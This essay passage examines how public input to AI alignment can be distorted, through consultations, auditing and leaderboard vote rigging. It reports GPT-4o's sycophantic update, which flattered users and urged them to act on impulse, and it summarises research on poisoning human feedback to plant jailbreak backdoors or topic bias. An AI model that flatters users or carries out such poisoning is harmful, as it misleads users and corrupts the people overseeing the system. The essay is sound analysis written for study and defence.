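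OpenAI focused on the largest disagreements and tried two ways of turning them into proposals. In the first, a researcher read people's explanations and suggested changes, and an AI model checked whether the explanations supported those changes. In the second, which was automated, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. The researcher noticed, for example, that people wanted a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The automated method can handle far more people, but its proposals depend on how one model interprets the text.

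OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes, made clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party. Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

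The refusal on political targeting is easy to defend. Participants compared answers to individual requests without weighing the wider effects, and a message that looks harmless alone could do damage when a campaign sends a million versions of it. But OpenAI could use the same argument against almost any public preference it finds inconvenient, because participants never see the whole system. It did not ask them whether they still wanted tailored content after hearing the objection. Nor did it ask them to approve the final wording of the changes, an omission it lists among the study's limitations.

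None of these exercises was binding on the organisation that ran the system. Bachmann and colleagues cite a scale of democratic involvement that runs from minimal consultation to substantive collective control, and both companies' exercises fall near the consultation end. As of March 2026, staff from across OpenAI still approved the final text of its Model Spec, although *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public input among the sources of revisions. Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to help decide whether a system should exist at all, but participants who rank four chatbot answers cannot say that they would rather not have the chatbot.

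### The GPT-4o update

Ongoing user feedback can distort a system even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

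Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while user ratings give them 5 and 8.

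| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Candid |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | Candid |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | Flattering |

Neither score changes from row to row, and every user rated honestly. The designers changed only the weight, and the better behaviour lost once the weight passed two thirds. A rule that combines signals can therefore be biased towards whatever people enjoy at the moment they click. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

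*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's flattery, partly because the company asked testers to look at tone and style but not flattery. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users liked the new version in trials comparing it with the old one, and the company released it. Those trials again relied on the approval of the same users whose ratings had helped cause the problem, so they were unlikely to correct it.

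This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. The company said it would give such concerns more weight in future and would directly steer the model away from flattery. It also concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default can suit all 500 million weekly users.

### Corrupted feedback

Honest ratings can do this much by accident, so deliberately false ones are a concern. Several experiments have measured how much of the feedback an attacker would have to control. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to make a model give harmful answers under conditions the attacker chose. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons badly damaged the reward model's ability to recognise harm under those conditions, but they had to corrupt about 5% before the effect reliably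 carried over to the finished chatbot.

An attacker with a less ambitious aim needs to corrupt less data. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) found that corrupting 1% to 5% of the comparisons could make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. That would be enough for an attacker who wants a chatbot to speak well of a company or a politician. Users would find this bias harder to notice than harmful answers, because each reply could look like an ordinary opinion.

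When a small group of contractors labels the data, one or two people could supply these shares. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, so one with an average share of the labels could have reached the lower half of that range, and two could have reached 5%. A percentage may also overstate the difficulty of attacking large systems. Souly and colleagues (2025) corrupted the text from which models first learn language, rather than human feedback, and found that an attack needed about 250 documents whether the model was small or more than 20 times larger, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

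When a model is trained on user ratings, anyone with an account is a possible attacker. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues showed that one user could change what a model told other users, using only prompts and rating buttons. All these experiments used models and training methods that the researchers controlled. A company that filters its ratings would be harder to attack, but companies rarely publish how they filter, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder.

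### Tampering, owners and governments

Someone who can edit the system directly doesn't need to corrupt its feedback. Chatbots usually receive a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the developer can change in minutes without retraining the model. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated topics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible. A few lines of text had overridden whatever the model had learned from many people's feedback, and the public noticed only because the result was so strange. An outsider who broke in and made a subtler change, such as slightly warmer language about one party, might go undetected for months.

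Owners and governments can get the same result by pressuring the people authorised to make changes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 an American executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A government is entitled to set conditions for what it buys, and some participants in a public consultation might agree with those conditions. But a company that wants the contract has a reason to change its model for everyone, whatever the participants said. Investors and advertisers have similar leverage, and they can use it in private.

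In its public Model Spec, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Employees can cite this promise when a superior or an official asks for a quiet change. OpenAI could still amend it, but argues that published rules constrain change because any alteration has to be explicit.

### Keeping the result intact

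The most useful protection against dishonest editing is a public record that tracks every contribution to the final text. For each statement, the record would show how people voted on it, who reworded or merged it, and, if it was dropped, why. The health official could still add her ten-year condition to policy C, but the record would show that no participant had proposed it. Designers could also give the same votes to two teams that don't communicate and compare the principles they write. Any large difference would come from the editors, not the public. Asking participants to approve the final wording would catch errors that both teams share.

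OpenAI released the data from its consultation, and Anthropic published the public constitution alongside a comparison with its own. Neither release shows what happened in the meetings where staff decided what to adopt. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed discussion of how people might misuse a model could help them do it. A company could still publish the number of proposals it rejected and the general reason for each.

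A faithful text is little use if the system doesn't follow it, so designers also have to test behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the document, partly because training lags behind revisions and can't cover every situation. The tests compare the model with the Model Spec, so they would miss any distortion introduced when OpenAI turned public input into that text. A developer can check the whole process by keeping some participants' answers out of the drafting and training, then testing whether the finished system agrees with those participants more than the old one did.

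Limiting each contributor's influence helps protect against corrupted feedback. Suppose an attacker needs to control 1% of a million ratings. Without a limit, one busy account could supply all 10,000. If the developer counts at most 20 ratings per account, the attacker needs 500 accounts and must get each one past any identity checks. The limit would also discount the honest views of the people who use the system most, and it would not fix the GPT-4o problem, in which millions of people each supplied a little of the same bias. Developers can look for undue influence more directly by retraining the reward model without the ratings from one contributor, or from a group of similar accounts, and checking how much its scores change. Doing this for every contributor would take a lot of computation, but a developer could start with those who supply the most data.

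The developer can guard against tampering by requiring two people to approve any change to the principles, the reward weights or the system prompt, and by keeping a log that neither of them can edit. After the Grok incident, xAI began publishing its system prompts and said it would add checks so that employees could not change them without review. Outsiders can now compare versions, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Requiring two approvals also offers little protection when the pressure comes from someone who employs both approvers.

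## Testing the process for manipulation

Approvals and logs do little good unless somebody outside the organisation can check them. Suppose the health service announces that policy B won a Borda count with 102 points, against 101 for policy C. A patients' group doubts the result and hires an auditor who has the authority to demand the records.

### What an outside auditor can check

The auditor first asks for the raw answers and the plan that the service wrote before the vote. The answers should include any that staff rejected, with the time and place each one arrived. The plan should give the options, the counting rule, any weights, and the grounds for rejecting an answer. With only the published totals, she could check little more than the addition.

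The file shows that 100 people voted and that staff rejected seven ballots as incomplete. All seven ranked the policies C, A, B. With them, C would have won by 115 to 102. Only 15 of the 100 people gave that ranking, so the chance that seven ballots picked at random would all have it is about one in 2.5 million. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but there may be an innocent explanation. The seven may all have come from one clinic for very sick patients, where the printed form had no space for a signature. If the plan required signatures, staff followed a clumsy rule. If they introduced the requirement after opening the ballots, the auditor should check whether they accepted any unsigned ballots that favoured B.

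She then recomputes the result with other rules, weights and populations that a reasonable person could have chosen. The full set of ballots produces a different winner under each of three rules. This alone is no sign of wrongdoing, since Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view for a correct method to find. She should worry more if every choice the service made favors the same option. Three rules, two weightings and two age limits make 12 combinations. If B wins under half of them, the service made a close call. If B wins only under the combination the service used, she needs to know why the service chose it, although opinion may have been so evenly divided that every choice mattered. She should also fix her own list of alternatives before computing anything, because an auditor who tries enough of them can overturn almost any close result, and her client may want her to.

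Identical ballots are weak evidence of manipulation when only six rankings are possible and 33 people honestly gave the same one. Besides running the usual checks for survey bots, the auditor can look at when ballots arrived and what people wrote in the comments. Thirty ballots in ten minutes, all with the same odd phrase, suggest a coordinated campaign. But sincere members of a kidney charity would produce the same pattern if the charity had emailed them a suggested reply. The auditor can contact some of the voters, or recount without the whole batch. If the recount gives the same winner, she doesn't need to find out who sent those ballots.

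None of this detects a problem with who took part, so she also puts the question to an independent random sample. Suppose 66% of the hundred voters prefer C to A, but only 52% of a random sample of 1,000 do. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. Somebody may have recruited C's supporters or kept A's away, or most of the voters may have been patients and their families, who had thought about the question for longer than people in the random sample. The auditor can test the second explanation by looking separately at people in the sample who have kidney disease in the family. She should also run a split-sample test on the wording, because a slanted question will slant the new answers too. The sample is too small to settle close contests, since she would need about 9,600 people to measure a 51–49 split to within one point.

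The last test compares the system's behaviour with the published result. If that result is policy C, the auditor can give the system 300 invented cases, each with one patient who has waited longest, one who would gain the most years, and one who is sickest. Suppose it passes over the sickest patient 60 times. Random errors would favour the other two about equally, so if 55 of those 60 kidneys go to the patient with the most years to gain, the system leans towards policy B. This could still have an ordinary cause. Hospital records may give life expectancy as a number but describe severity in vague prose, leading the software to rely on the number. A second run with complete records would show whether the lean remains. The auditor also has to confirm that she is testing the version that hospitals use.

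### The margin of manipulation

The auditor also wants to know how much interference it would take to change the winner. The *margin of manipulation* is the smallest number of ballots that somebody would have to change to do it. For the full hundred ballots, it depends on the rule:

- Under first-choice voting, A leads B by 34 to 33. If one A supporter moves to B, B wins by 34 to 33, so the margin is **one**.
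- Under pairwise majority, B beats C by 51 to 49. One changed ballot would only produce a tie. If two people change B, C, A to C, B, A, then C beats B by 51 to 49. C already beats A, so C wins and the margin is **two**.
- Under the Borda count, C leads B by 13 points. A single ballot can close the gap by at most four points, when C, A, B becomes B, A, C. Three such changes leave C ahead by 109 to 108, and a fourth puts B ahead by 110 to 107. The margin is **four**.

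Someone who can't alter ballots might add or remove them, but that takes more ballots. The table shows how many it takes to produce an outright new winner.

| Rule | Changed | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pairwise majority | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Borda count | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The auditor can use these numbers to decide when to stop. If she finds five suspicious ballots in the full Borda count, C would still win without them, whatever rankings they contain, but if she finds nine, she has to recount. The margin grows with the electorate. If a million people voted in the same proportions, overturning the result would take 5,001 changed ballots under first-choice voting, 10,001 under pairwise majority and 32,501 under the Borda count.

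A small margin is not evidence of manipulation, because honest votes are often close, and a large margin is not evidence of a clean process. When the official leaves policy B off the ballot, C beats A by 66 to 34, and reversing the result would take 17 changed ballots. By this measure, the vote she rigged is much more secure than any of the three honest counts. The margin is calculated only from the votes cast on the options offered, so it can't show bias in what the service asked or whom it asked.

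### False votes on a model leaderboard

Researchers have measured most of these effects on leaderboards that rank AI models by human votes. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, as RLHF does, so its rankings behave much like a Borda count. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), companies have a motive to cheat because customers and investors treat the rankings as a sign of quality.

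*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. In both votes, the model that took first place after the removal had lost to a small open model on an ordinary programming question. The two models competing for first place were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the near-tie may reflect their similarity more than any weakness in the voting.

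Lifting a model past clearly better rivals takes more effort. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with the site's developers, estimated that it would take 696 false votes to move the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Because few pairs include the favoured model, the rigger would need about 45,000 comparisons to cast the 696 votes and about 206,000 to cast the 3,127.

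Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a rigger can raise a favoured model's ranking by casting false votes in contests between other models, because the formula scores all the models together. They added 20,000 simulated false votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The favoured models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the rigger cast false votes only in contests that included them. In these simulations, the rigger always knew which models had written the answers. When this was hidden in half the contests, the gain fell to between four and six places.

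Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Fewer than 2,000 false votes could move many models up two or three places, and 10,000 could move some up by as many as 20. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as the margin does in the kidney vote. Arena's main leaderboard has more than five million votes, so at that rate moving up two or three places would take up to 100,000 false votes.

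All these attacks were simulated. Arena's operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no real attempt to rig the rankings, though a careful one would be hard to notice. They already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and they were adding logins and more bot checks. Min and colleagues tested two other defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one crude strategy. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records worked less well, and even a strict filter let the better strategies gain six or seven places. Such a filter would probably also have discarded the two programming votes that decided first place, though nothing suggests those votes were dishonest.

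Fleisig and colleagues also moved models up by as many as 15 places using only sincere votes, by changing the mix of questions. For example, adding contests in Hungarian took one model from 33rd to 18th. An auditor who looked for false votes would find none, and a sudden rise in Hungarian questions might only mean that a Hungarian newspaper had written about the site. She would have to compare the mix of questions with what people normally ask. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight, but somebody would still have to decide what the groups are.

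### Choosing which result to publish

A company can also gain by choosing what to enter. In April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. They released more than 2,000 of its contests for public review and added the version that anyone could download, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The auditor's last test is meant to catch this. Yet Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, despite its headline, notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental.

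Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. This inflates scores even when the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck and the highest is usually a lucky one. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

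Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, and it was right that the gap proves little. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that published only the higher score would still have benefited from luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

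Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle it, since their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any company could test variants, and that helping companies find their best model was good. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its own rankings. Willison was disappointed that an early reply from Arena didn't address the point about unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well each company was doing.

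Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, if Arena tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But a company can still withdraw an unreleased variant, and Arena shares that variant's results only with the company. According to the policy, anyone can audit the leaderboard using public data, though Arena releases only "a fraction" of what it collects. Outsiders can therefore check the method on some of the votes, but they can't reproduce the full ranking or see which variants a company discarded.

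### Which rules are hardest to rig

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates a margin of manipulation for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that need no human voters. It treats each task as a voter that ranks the models. A developer who trains a model on the answers to a task in effect bribes that voter. For each model, the paper calculates the smallest number of tasks that would have to be bribed to bring it to the top. The table gives the median across all models.

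| How the benchmark combines tasks | MMLU (57 tasks) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The average win rate is the share of rivals that a model matches or beats, averaged over the tasks. Without ties, it ranks models exactly as a Borda count does, so the Borda count was the hardest rule to rig on both benchmarks, as it is in the kidney vote. Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig under this rule is too hard for any known efficient method in the worst case. That offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved both of these real cases.

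The analysis deliberately favors the cheater by assuming that training on a task brings a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. The medians describe a typical model, and a model already near the top may need far fewer tasks.

The comparison reverses when someone adds copies of a model instead of changing ballots. Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of one model to the leaderboard and moved another model up by as many as 15 places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* also found in simulations that some models could climb substantially when their makers entered one or a few copies. Under pairwise majority, copies can't affect the contest between two other models. An auditor who calculated only how many ballots somebody would have to change would therefore overestimate the Borda count's resistance to manipulation.

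Fleisig and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of copies by giving extra weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. They took the idea from a version of the Borda count used in Nauru. Political scientists have found that extra candidates and tactical votes seem far less effective there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count.

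### From model rankings to moral values

A reward model that uses the same formula to learn from people's moral judgements would also be vulnerable to false votes, skewed questions and copied options.

The numbers from leaderboards don't apply as well to votes on policy. Leaderboards list dozens or hundreds of models, many with nearly equal scores, and Fleisig and colleagues found that a model just below a cluster of close rivals was among the easiest to move. A gain of 15 places there may reflect only a small change in score. A vote on three kidney policies has too few options for such a cluster, and its margin could be anything from one ballot to half the electorate.

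Some of the defences would do harm if used on moral questions. When a visitor prefers a weak model's answer to a strong one's, it is reasonable to suspect a mistake or a false vote. But an unusual answer to a moral question is often just a minority view, and a filter would remove it. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. That makes sense on a site that hides the models' names, because an honest visitor has no easy way to favour one. But an honest voter who believes that the sickest should come first will favour policy C every time.

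Arena could also check Meta's entry by ranking the model that people actually received. The kidney auditor has no such independent check on what the public values. She can compare the vote with another survey, but that survey also depends on someone's decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. She can use the records to prove that staff rejected seven ballots and that C would have won the Borda count if those ballots had been included, but not to determine whether the service should have used a Borda count at all.

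## Judging which manipulations are wrong and when the result is legitimate

An auditor can prove that staff rejected seven ballots, but somebody still has to decide whether that was wrong. Asking the public doesn't settle it. Suppose the official uses a false survival figure to win seven voters over to policy B, and the health service then holds a vote on whether to disregard her campaign. Those seven also vote, and they believe the figure. If someone has killed everybody who disagreed with him, none of the survivors will object when polled. Baum concludes that the standard for judging manipulation has to come from outside the combined values, because the choice of standard affects what those values turn out to be.

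### Baum's three tests

Baum suggests three ways to tell a good manipulation from a bad one:

- The *approval test* asks whether an existing social choice process supports or opposes it. In a democracy, this mostly means looking up the law.
- The *design test* asks whether it gives the process a better or worse specification of standing, measurement or aggregation.
- The *ethics test* asks whether it is good or bad according to an ethical theory that does not rely on social choice, such as utilitarianism.

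He offers these tests as a starting point and does not rank them. He applies the design test to women's suffrage and all three tests to killing. The table fills in the other results for those two cases and adds ethics teaching and disinformation as cases.

| Manipulation | Approval test | Design test | Ethics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage | Depends on the date | Good | Good on most theories |
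| Ethics teaching | Usually allowed | Good if the aim is to measure considered values, otherwise neutral | Depends on what is taught |
| Disinformation | Partly banned | Bad if the aim is to measure informed values, otherwise neutral | Bad on most theories |
| Killing opponents | Bad where a democratic process has outlawed it | Neutral if only living people count | Bad on nearly all theories |

Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in national elections by about two to one in 1959 and accepted it by about two to one in 1971. Giving women the vote was therefore bad in 1960 and good in 1972 under the approval test, although the arguments for it had hardly changed. It was good in both years under the design test, but only if the person applying the test already believed that women should count. A man who thought each household should have one vote would have called the old design better.

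Killing passes the design test in the table, which is an odd result. If all living adults have standing, a dead person no longer has it, so leaving her out of the count is not an error. Baum says killing fails the approval test wherever a society has outlawed it through a social choice process. In an authoritarian country whose laws did not come from such a process, it fails only the ethics test. He takes this as a reason not to base AI ethics exclusively on social choice. Designers could avoid the odd result by freezing the list of participants, but their reason for freezing it would be that killing is wrong.

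Teaching and disinformation both change what people think before their views are accurately counted. The design test can separate them only if the designers have said that they want to measure considered values. If the designers only want to record present opinion, the test gives them no grounds to object to either. Philosophers call the ideal form of considered values *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which no further information, argument or reflection would change a person's views. Good teaching should move people towards that state, while disinformation moves them away from it. A lie doesn't always fail the ethics test. A utilitarian might approve of the official's false figure if policy B really did save more years of life, while a follower of Kant would not.

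The approval test defers to an earlier count, which somebody may also have manipulated, as when a gerrymandered legislature passes a law that allows gerrymandering. The design test depends on some view of what makes a design better. So the ethics test has to settle most cases, and people disagree about ethics, which is why designers turned to social choice. The tests are still useful because they make critics say exactly what they object to. For example, the official who adopts pairwise majorities because they favour policy B passes the first two tests, since no law forbids her choice and the rule is respectable. A critic has to object that she is dishonest about her reasons, which requires an ethical theory in which honesty matters.

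### Deception, pressure and bypassing reason

Moral philosophers usually start from how one person influences another. On one account, a manipulator bypasses his victim's reason, for example by repeating a slogan until it feels true. On another, he tricks her into a false belief or a misplaced emotion. On a third, he pressures her without using force, for example by making her feel that she would lose a friend if she refused. Each account has trouble with cases that fit the others. A lie usually works through the victim's reasoning by giving her a false premise, and someone under social pressure may understand exactly what is happening.

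These accounts can distinguish cases that the design test treats alike. The official persuades her seven converts if she wins them over with sound evidence, but deceives them if she uses the false survival figure. Doctors apply pressure if they hint that patients who support policy B will get better care. The biased writing assistants from earlier experiments are harder to classify because they used no obvious lies or pressure. "Bypassing reason" fits best, though the users read and judged every suggestion.

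Emotional appeals are another hard case. A photograph of a dying patient may overwhelm a voter's judgement, or it may show her something that a table of survival rates left out. Anyone who wants to ban the first kind of appeal has to distinguish it from the second.

The philosophical accounts also leave out many of the ways a count can go wrong. The official who leaves policy B off the ballot and someone who gerrymanders regions need not change anyone's mind. Killing is the most extreme form of coercion, which philosophers often treat separately from manipulation. A regulator who banned only deceiving participants would therefore leave the rules of the vote unprotected.

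### Fairness and legitimacy

A process can be free of all these abuses and still treat people unfairly or lack the authority to bind them. *Fairness* concerns how the process treats people, while *legitimacy* concerns whether the people bound by the result, including those who lost, have good reason to accept it.

The requirements of fairness conflict. Giving everyone an equal say does not protect minorities, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that majority preference may also clash with individual liberty, even when combining preferences is technically possible. Redress for past exclusion conflicts with an equal say more directly. Suppose five of a hundred voters belong to a people who would have made up 20% of the electorate if not for past killings. To give them 20% of the total weight, the designers would have to count each of their ballots 4.75 times. They would also have to assume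 that these five hold the views a larger community would have held. Finally, they would have to decide who belongs to that community, which gives outsiders a reason to claim membership.

An unequal process can still be legitimate. At 412 Food Rescue, the participants had given the staff the most weight, so the other groups had a reason to accept having less. But if a foreign company gave every kidney patient an equal vote and protected every minority, the patients could still reasonably question its authority to run the process. In an earlier essay on justice and AI, Gabriel asks for both legitimacy and fairness. He wants AI systems used where norms of justice apply to meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and promote fair outcomes with particular attention to the worst-off.

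*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) examines why the public's consent should matter. Designers can't justify an AI's rules by appealing to the correct ethical view, because reasonable people disagree about which view is correct, and even about whether ethics has correct answers. Letting the affected people decide is an attempt to justify the rules politically when a theoretical justification is missing.

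That justification is most needed when an AI restricts what people can do. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, nobody has coerced her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the people who wrote its rules have coerced her through it. On this view, the kidney system needs far more justification than a chatbot with many competitors, because a patient cannot turn to another supply of kidneys. Competition between chatbots helps less if they all refuse the same requests, and Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned as well as against monopolies.

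They also doubt that the public will agree on enough to guide the AI. People who disagree deeply may agree only on a few minimal principles, which would leave most of the AI's behaviour undecided. Whoever decides the rest then imposes values on people who never accepted them.

### Voting on how to vote

Somebody has to set up the process, so any claim that its result is legitimate also faces Prasad's democratic imposition problem. Steingrüber and Baum call much the same difficulty a bootstrapping problem. Even the requirement that votes be free and equal is a moral assumption, and if nobody can justify it to the people who reject it, the result of the vote is not justified either.

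A preliminary vote on the counting rule may help little in the kidney example. Suppose the health service asks the hundred people to choose the rule, and each of them ranks the rules by how much she likes their winners. First-choice voting selects policy A, pairwise majority selects B and the Borda count selects C, so each person ranks the rules in the same order as the policies.

| Rule used to choose the rule | Rule that wins |
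|---|---|
| First-choice voting | First-choice voting |
| Pairwise majority | Pairwise majority |
| Borda count | Borda count |

Whichever rule is used to count a vote on the rules, that rule wins, because people are in effect voting on the policies the rules would produce. The official can therefore let the people choose the rule and still decide the outcome, by picking the method for counting their votes. If people instead judged the rules on their merits, before they knew which policy each would favour, the same rule might win under all three methods. The service would then have a much better answer to anyone who complained that it had imposed the rule.

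A process can also gain legitimacy after a bad start, but only if people can really change it later. Swiss women had no vote in the referendum that enfranchised them, but they could vote in the elections that followed and help change the rules. An AI company that keeps a veto over every revision can't claim legitimacy on these grounds.

### Sham votes

Baum compares the worst case to *electoral authoritarianism*, in which a regime holds elections but manipulates them so heavily that its leaders are sure to stay in power. Such elections have the outward form of social choice, and their purpose is to make the rulers look legitimate. Baum fears that unconditional praise for AI social choice makes it easier for designers to use a biased process in the same way. A large majority, such as the 66% for C when the official left policy B off the ballot, may only make the biased process look more legitimate.

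Buyl and colleagues warn of a similar danger. If nobody examines how annotators use their discretion, they write, training from preferences may become a "kangaroo court", with arbitrary judgements and nobody accountable for them. Carelessness could produce a kangaroo court without anyone planning the verdict, whereas a sham election requires somebody to fix the outcome.

Weak consultation becomes a sham when a company presents the result as the public's decision although no answers could have changed it. A company that asks for advice and then rejects some of it, as OpenAI did when it publicly listed a proposal it had refused, has deceived nobody. Outsiders can check for a sham by asking the company beforehand what result would make it change course, and then seeing whether it does.

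Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue more broadly that crowdsourced judgements, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give morally controversial outputs political legitimacy, according to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary by their research group, MINT. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a system, and that either experts or the public could decide which values go in. They are right in principle, but a company that hires annotators, trains on their choices and releases the result has often settled both the technique and the values at once, without a separate decision that the public could have joined.

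### Agreeing on principles

One way to seek legitimacy is to ask people which principles they could accept from one another, instead of trying to satisfy their combined preferences. In *A Matter of Principle*, a talk and also a paper with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticises two popular targets for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Neither target gives enough guidance to systems that serve many parties in different settings, or adequately addresses the need to justify an AI's actions to the people affected, who disagree about what is valuable. Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should instead follow whatever principles a fair process produces.

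The same objection applies to matching preferences. A patient who is denied a donor kidney because 51 people outvoted 49 may ask why the majority's preferences should decide her treatment. "More people wanted it" is a weak answer. She might accept losing if people had agreed, before anyone knew who would fall ill, to treat the sickest first.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) develops a related view, *contractualism*, in which AI systems follow norms that people with different values could agree on. It argues that agreeing on norms is likely to be far easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, unless people are willing to let a few actors decide how to weight those preferences for all humanity. The kidney voters, for instance, might agree that nobody may buy a place on the list while still disagreeing about policies A, B and C.

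But somebody has to decide what makes the process fair and who takes part, so the imposition problem returns. The contractualist version can also use norms that people *would* agree on under suitable conditions, even if they never have. This has the same weakness as extrapolated values, because a designer can imagine a negotiation that ends where she wants, with no real participants who could refuse to agree. Even agreed principles leave room for discretion, so *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* argues that an account of alignment has to cover how principles are interpreted as well as how they are chosen.

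### The case for open social choice

Supporters of social choice can answer that developers already combine people's values, and do it badly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the way RLHF combines these values as opaque or flawed. A developer who refuses to choose a voting rule still uses the one in the training formula.

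They would add an explicit step for combining people's judgements. In ordinary RLHF, one person may rank the answers to each question. In their *reinforcement learning from collective human feedback*, a jury ranks the same answers, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined list. An auditor could rerun the combining step, and critics could argue about the specific rule. However, the developer would need judgements from several people instead of one.

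Another version learns to predict each person's ratings from features such as age or country, then averages the predictions for a simulated population that matches the real one. This could correct for a small, unusual group of annotators. It also allows a new kind of manipulation, because whoever chooses the features and the simulated population decides whose opinions count. People may never learn that the system predicted their opinions and counted them as votes.

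Conitzer and colleagues expect a fairer system, more accurate answers to factual questions, and wider public acceptance. *Condorcet's jury theorem* gives some mathematical support for the second benefit. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. A successful disinformation campaign can make people's judgments less accurate and less independent. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could hold their own vote and claim the same benefit, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer. That assumption is reasonable for survival rates, but it is disputed for questions such as who deserves a kidney.

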